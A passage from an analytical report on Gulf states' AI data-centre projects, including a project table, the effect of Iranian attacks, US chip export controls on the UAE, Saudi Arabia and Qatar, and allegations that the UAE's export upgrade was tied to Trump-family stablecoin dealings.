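Qatar's venture with Brookfield has taken the same approach. Its most specific project so far is at Drax, a power station in northern England. MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reports that the venture will supply capital for a site of more than 1 GW. The first phase would provide up to 100 MW, cost £2.5 billion and open in early 2028. It still needs planning permission, an anchor tenant and final investment decisions, according to Drax's *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*. The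 first phase alone would be larger than all known new construction in Qatar.

The table shows the furthest stage each project had clearly reached by early December 2026. Some rows may overlap, since the chips Humain buys with its loans could be part of the Nvidia expansion.

| Project | Size | Stage | Latest news |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | | | |
| Humain and Nvidia, Blackwell phase | 14 MW | Announced, installation due from late 2026 | October 2026 |
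| Humain and Nvidia, Vera Rubin phase | 70 MW | Announced, awaiting final agreements | October 2026 |
| Humain and AMD | 500 MW | Announced | August 2026 |
| Humain and AWS | More than $5 billion | Announced | August 2026 |
| Humain and xAI | About 500 MW | Announced | November 2025 |
| Oxagon | 360 MW | Contracted, under construction | October 2026 |
| Riyadh | 100 MW | Announced, seeking a builder | October 2026 |
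| Chips under the state loans | About 25 MW | Financed | November 2026 |
| **Abu Dhabi** | | | |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Contracted, under construction | October 2026 |
| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | Announced, under revision | September 2026 |
| **Qatar** | | | |
| Qai and Brookfield compute centre | Part of $20 billion | Announced | December 2025 |
| Qai's chips at MEEZA | Unknown | Contracted, being installed | October 2026 |
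| New MEEZA data centre | Perhaps 14 MW | Contracted | September 2026 |
| Syntys | 20 MW | Contracted, under construction | November 2026 |
| MEEZA lease to a cloud company | 3.6 MW | Contracted, in an operational facility | December 2026 |
| **Abroad** | | | |
| Aligned (MGX and partners) | More than 5 GW, including planned sites | Operating in part | November 2026 |
| French campus (MGX and partners) | Up to 3 GW | Announced | November 2026 |
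| Drax (Qai and Brookfield) | More than 1 GW | Announced | November 2026 |

### What a compute hub needs

The Gulf's strongest advantage in attracting data centres is its power supply. American developers often wait years for a grid connection, while a Gulf government can plan the power station and the data centre together. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The plan is to supply it from nuclear, solar and gas plants. A country cannot export the gas it burns for computing, so it normally loses export revenue. When tankers cannot leave the Gulf, it loses much less, and a data centre becomes one of the few ways to sell the energy abroad.

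Heat partly offsets this advantage. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and cooling equipment has to work harder when the air outside is above 40°C. Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool, but most Gulf tap water comes from desalination plants, which use a lot of energy. Closed liquid loops save water but use more electricity for fans and chillers. A large data centre in the desert is still possible, but the same power supply runs fewer chips there in August than it would in Norway.

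The US Department of Commerce expects the Abu Dhabi campus to serve people within 3,200 km of the UAE, who make up nearly half of humanity. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds, so a round trip would take at least 32 milliseconds, compared with about 110 milliseconds to a data centre 11,000 km away in the eastern United States. The saving matters for live speech or for controlling machines, but a chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer will not notice it, and training a model does not require users nearby. The cables are also vulnerable, because many of the region's links to Europe and Asia run through the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz, where repair ships cannot easily work during a war.

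Customers may be harder to secure than electricity. Some will choose a site because of the law that applies there. Qai, for example, offers Qatari businesses computing that keeps their data under Qatari jurisdiction. The three states hardly compete for these customers, because a Saudi ministry is unlikely to send its files to Abu Dhabi or Doha. But each home market is small, so to fill gigawatts of capacity the states need American developers and cloud companies, which can choose among all three and many other places. Abu Dhabi is ahead with these companies because OpenAI and Oracle are partners in its first phase. Saudi Arabia's Humain has an unnamed American customer and a preliminary agreement with Nebius.

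### The war with Iran

In March 2026, a month after the war began, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centre sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Cloud companies normally keep copies of a customer's data at several nearby sites, so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the service. This precaution doesn't work if an attack hits two sites in the same country. Customers can keep another copy abroad, but that gives them less reason to use data centres in the Gulf.

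In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target and showing its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Abu Dhabi has been changing its plans since then. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the single 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Both accounts may be accurate, because the first phase is going ahead with some added protection and the changes mostly concern the other 4 GW. State-backed companies kept building through the war after taking steps to protect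 their workers, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain also says its timetable has not changed.

Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but more expensive to build, because each site needs its own substation, backup power, cooling and guards. Thousands of chips training one model together exchange data constantly, which is easiest inside a single building. A scattered campus would therefore suit answering users better than the largest training runs. Reuters could not establish how much the revisions would add to the cost or the schedule.

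The risk differs among the three states. Saudi Arabia's Oxagon is on the Red Sea, much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi or Doha, though missiles can still reach it. Qatar has so little under construction that it can move its plans abroad and lose almost nothing, as the Drax project suggests. Abu Dhabi has the most to lose because it has built the most, and its first 200 MW will run beside an air base that Iran has already attacked.

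## How US chip export rules treat the three states differently

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, but American law still covers the chips because BIS also controls goods made abroad with American technology. An exporter must apply to BIS for a licence before sending a powerful AI chip to a restricted country. The application states how many chips will be sent, who will receive them (the ultimate consignee) and who will use them (the end users). BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions such as audits. An approval covers only the stated quantity. Sending the chips on to another country, or transferring them to another company in the same country, may require a further licence.

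The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its export restrictions partly on Country Groups. D:4 covers countries under missile-technology restrictions, D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and A:5 covers favoured partners. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for AI chips to D:4 countries, which then included all three Gulf states.

Refusal of a US export licence for chips can ruin a data centre that is otherwise ready, because the owner has already paid for the land, the buildings and the grid connection. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats access to competitive chips as a critical factor for any data centre outside the United States. Lenders also worry about access to chips.

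### How Abu Dhabi gained access

Huawei, a Chinese technology company blacklisted by the US, used to supply G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out these purchases (Fortune, 2023). Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed its Huawei equipment, moved work onto Microsoft's cloud and let Microsoft audit how it used the technology. Senate Banking Democrats, in *American National Security for Sale* (2026), doubt that the break was complete, because G42 reportedly moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm.

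A preliminary agreement between the United States and the UAE in May 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% for G42, though each shipment still needed permission. At Humain's average of 3.1 kW per chip, 500,000 chips would need about 1.55 GW, so importing the maximum every year would fill the planned 5 GW campus in a little over three years. G42's 100,000 would need 310 MW.

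The US Commerce Department was slow to approve chip exports. Middle East Eye relayed reports from later in 2025 that the department had approved sales to neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE, and that officials were debating whether to allow direct sales to one of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. On 19 November 2025 the department authorised the sale of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips to G42. It approved sales to Humain in the same announcement, reportedly for the same number of chips.

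The 35,000 Blackwell chips were about a third of G42's share for one year. At 2.3 kW each, they would use about 80 MW, or 160 MW if the department was counting modules that hold two processors. Both figures are below the 200 MW of Stargate UAE's opening phase, so that phase needed further approvals.

By February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system for the US government. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress that the system would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of export rules.

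### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5. Countries in A:5 can normally buy AI chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule published in the Federal Register, makes an exception for the UAE: AI chips sent there still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved entities.

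The approved entities are UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Amazon can send chips to its own Emirati data centre without a licence, but an Emirati bank needs one to import them. Mubadala needs one too, because the approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations. G42 cannot use its approval to buy chips for an unapproved company. Anthropic is not on the list, although MGX owns part of the company.

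MGX is not on the list either. BIS intends to "favorably review" licence applications that involve MGX and semiconductors or servers for the UAE. Approval is therefore likely, but someone must still apply, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* contrasts headlines about broad new access with the practical benefits for some commercial companies in the UAE.

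A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role in this decision to the Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences.

### G42's April deadline

G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their approval beyond 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies by then. The rule does not define a US company. TNW cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that gives an American majority shareholder or a new vehicle in the United States as the two options.

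The idea had been public since July. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited The Wall Street Journal's report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. The Jerusalem Post, citing the same newspaper, described a larger plan in which American investors would own most of the company. A small sale would change little, since Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already hold shares.

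Bloomberg described the September talks as exploratory and said no final decisions had been made. G42 declined to comment. By early December, neither G42 nor a buyer had announced a deal.

American ownership would remove the April deadline, but G42 would still depend on US policy. The eight American companies have their access under the same rule as G42, and BIS can amend such a rule without public notice or comment, as it did in July. TNW therefore overstates the security of American ownership when it argues that ownership would turn a licence into a property right that needs no renewal.

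If the approval lapsed, G42 would have to seek licences for new chips. The American companies would keep their access, so OpenAI or Oracle could still bring chips to the Abu Dhabi campus. The deadline therefore threatens G42's own computing business more than Abu Dhabi's role as a host. A majority sale would protect that business, but the emirate would lose control of it.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

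The July rule changed only the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia and Qatar stayed in D:4, and BIS's November 2026 rule keeps the licence requirement for that group.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country Group | A:5 | D:4 | D:4 |
| Recipients that BIS has listed as free of the licence requirement | Government agencies, G42, Core42, eight US companies | None | None |
| What the main state-backed AI company needs | G42: no licence until 6 April 2027 | Humain: a licence that covers each order | Qai: a licence that covers each order |

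Humain's 2025 approval, reportedly for 35,000 chips, may be enough for its current plans. Its 84 MW expansion with Nvidia needs about 27,000. But if the Commerce Department measures the limit in computing power rather than chip count, the 21,000 faster Vera Rubin chips in that plan would use up much more of it. Humain's target of up to 600,000 chips is about 17 times the approved number, though some of those chips are for American sites and need no export licence.

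Qai needed a licence for the chips it is now installing if they are powerful enough to fall under the controls. The same applies to the cloud company that is leasing 3.6 MW from MEEZA, even if that company is American. Amazon or Microsoft can equip a data centre in Abu Dhabi with such chips without a BIS licence, but would need one in Riyadh or Doha. This puts Saudi Arabia and Qatar at a disadvantage when they compete for American tenants, because a tenant that needs computing quickly will add the wait for a licence to the construction time.

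### What the November 2026 rule demands

Export controls used to cover shipments of chips but not remote use of them, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could rent them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

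The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's older H100 scores about 15,800 and its Blackwell B200 about 36,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The 330 B200s would need less than 1 MW of power. A Gulf operator could pass the threshold with one medium-sized Chinese customer.

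Splitting that customer's work among several sites would not help, because BIS counts data centres that are linked to share work as one. This matters for Abu Dhabi, which may replace its single campus with a network of sites.

Operators have to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, since the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. They also have to watch for changes, because a data centre that imported its chips for a permitted use needs a licence if it later supplies Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt.

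G42's approval does not exempt it from any of this, because the new control is in the end-use and end-user part of the regulations, which the July rule left in force for approved entities. BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists a downgrade in export status among the possible consequences, so the UAE could lose the status it has only just gained if it tolerates evasion.

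### The argument over selling

Supporters of the sales often argue that the Gulf will buy AI chips from someone. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China. G42's earlier purchases from Huawei partly support this, but Huawei would also need enough chips to sell. The UAE alone wanted 500,000 a year, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China.

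Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) listed AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, all American companies, as the other suppliers G42 was considering for its campus. G42 had already promised to stop using Huawei, so the list does not show what it would buy if Washington refused all chip exports. Still, an American refusal in 2025 would mostly have left the Gulf with fewer chips. The argument that the Gulf would buy from China instead will become stronger if Chinese companies can make many more chips than they need at home.

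The next claim is that American chips bring American influence. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called the 2025 agreement a milestone towards "U.S. AI dominance", as The Cipher Brief reported. The best evidence for this claim is the concessions G42 has made. It gave up Huawei, accepted Microsoft's audits, built the monitoring system and is now considering American owners. In July the UAE also reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

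In *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, Adamson (2025) warned the administration to be wary of the UAE's efforts to win its favour and get more chips. The concern is that officials who want the $1.4 trillion the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States may find it harder to refuse an export licence.

Washington's influence also depends on what it can still withhold. Chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working, but a data centre needs a new generation every few years to stay competitive. Washington keeps its influence if it licenses exports case by case, and would lose much of it by granting permanent licence-free access. G42's temporary approval is a compromise between the two, and the talks about a sale suggest that the deadline is having an effect.

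The most disputed claim is that safeguards can keep the technology from China. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and Helberg has called G42's monitoring system "unprecedented". Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected criticism of the July rule as inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The company says the new status will make AI more secure.

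Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, disagrees. In an August letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she calls the UAE a leading transit point for the illegal diversion of controlled technology to China and the Middle East. She notes that, unlike every other country in A:5, it belongs to none of the international export control regimes. She also cites a Politico report that the administration overruled career staff who had warned of the risks. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of BIS considers the bureau's enforcement understaffed.

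The most damaging allegation is that G42 technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to the Financial Times. Middle East Eye reported that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. The alleged transfer happened before G42 broke with Huawei, so it does not show that today's safeguards fail. But inspectors who count chips would not have caught it, because software can leave a country without any hardware.

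Safeguards work better against the physical removal of chips than against remote use. A modern AI server rack weighs more than a tonne, and an inspector can check that it is still in place, but a Chinese company using chips remotely can conceal its identity by going through a subsidiary or a reseller. G42's monitoring system and the November rule both address remote use, but they rely on operators knowing who their customers are and on officials having time to check.

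### The stablecoin dispute

Warren also alleges that the UAE bought its access. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer can invest the dollars it receives for the tokens and keep the interest, which on $2 billion at a 4% yield is $80 million a year. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that each year while the tokens stay in circulation.

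According to their report, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million of this up front, and G42's chief executive later joined World Liberty's board. When BIS announced the July rule, Warren called it a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

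The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a reply on Trump's behalf that his children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict of interest. This answers only part of the charge, because such a trust does not stop him from knowing what his family owns or from benefiting when it gains value. In February, Helberg told Congress that the accusation assumed the UAE had obtained something it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. BIS justifies the July rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support in the war with Iran.

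The November 2025 approvals fit Helberg's account, since Humain also received one. The July upgrade is harder to explain by a general wish to export, because only the UAE received it, though the country's role in the war is another possible reason. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that nothing in the rule shows that the World Liberty dealings influenced it, but the text of a regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence. Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office has asked for the internal recommendations and dissents behind the decision, and whether the president or his staff requested it. Those records would be much better evidence than the order of events, which is most of what the public has so far.
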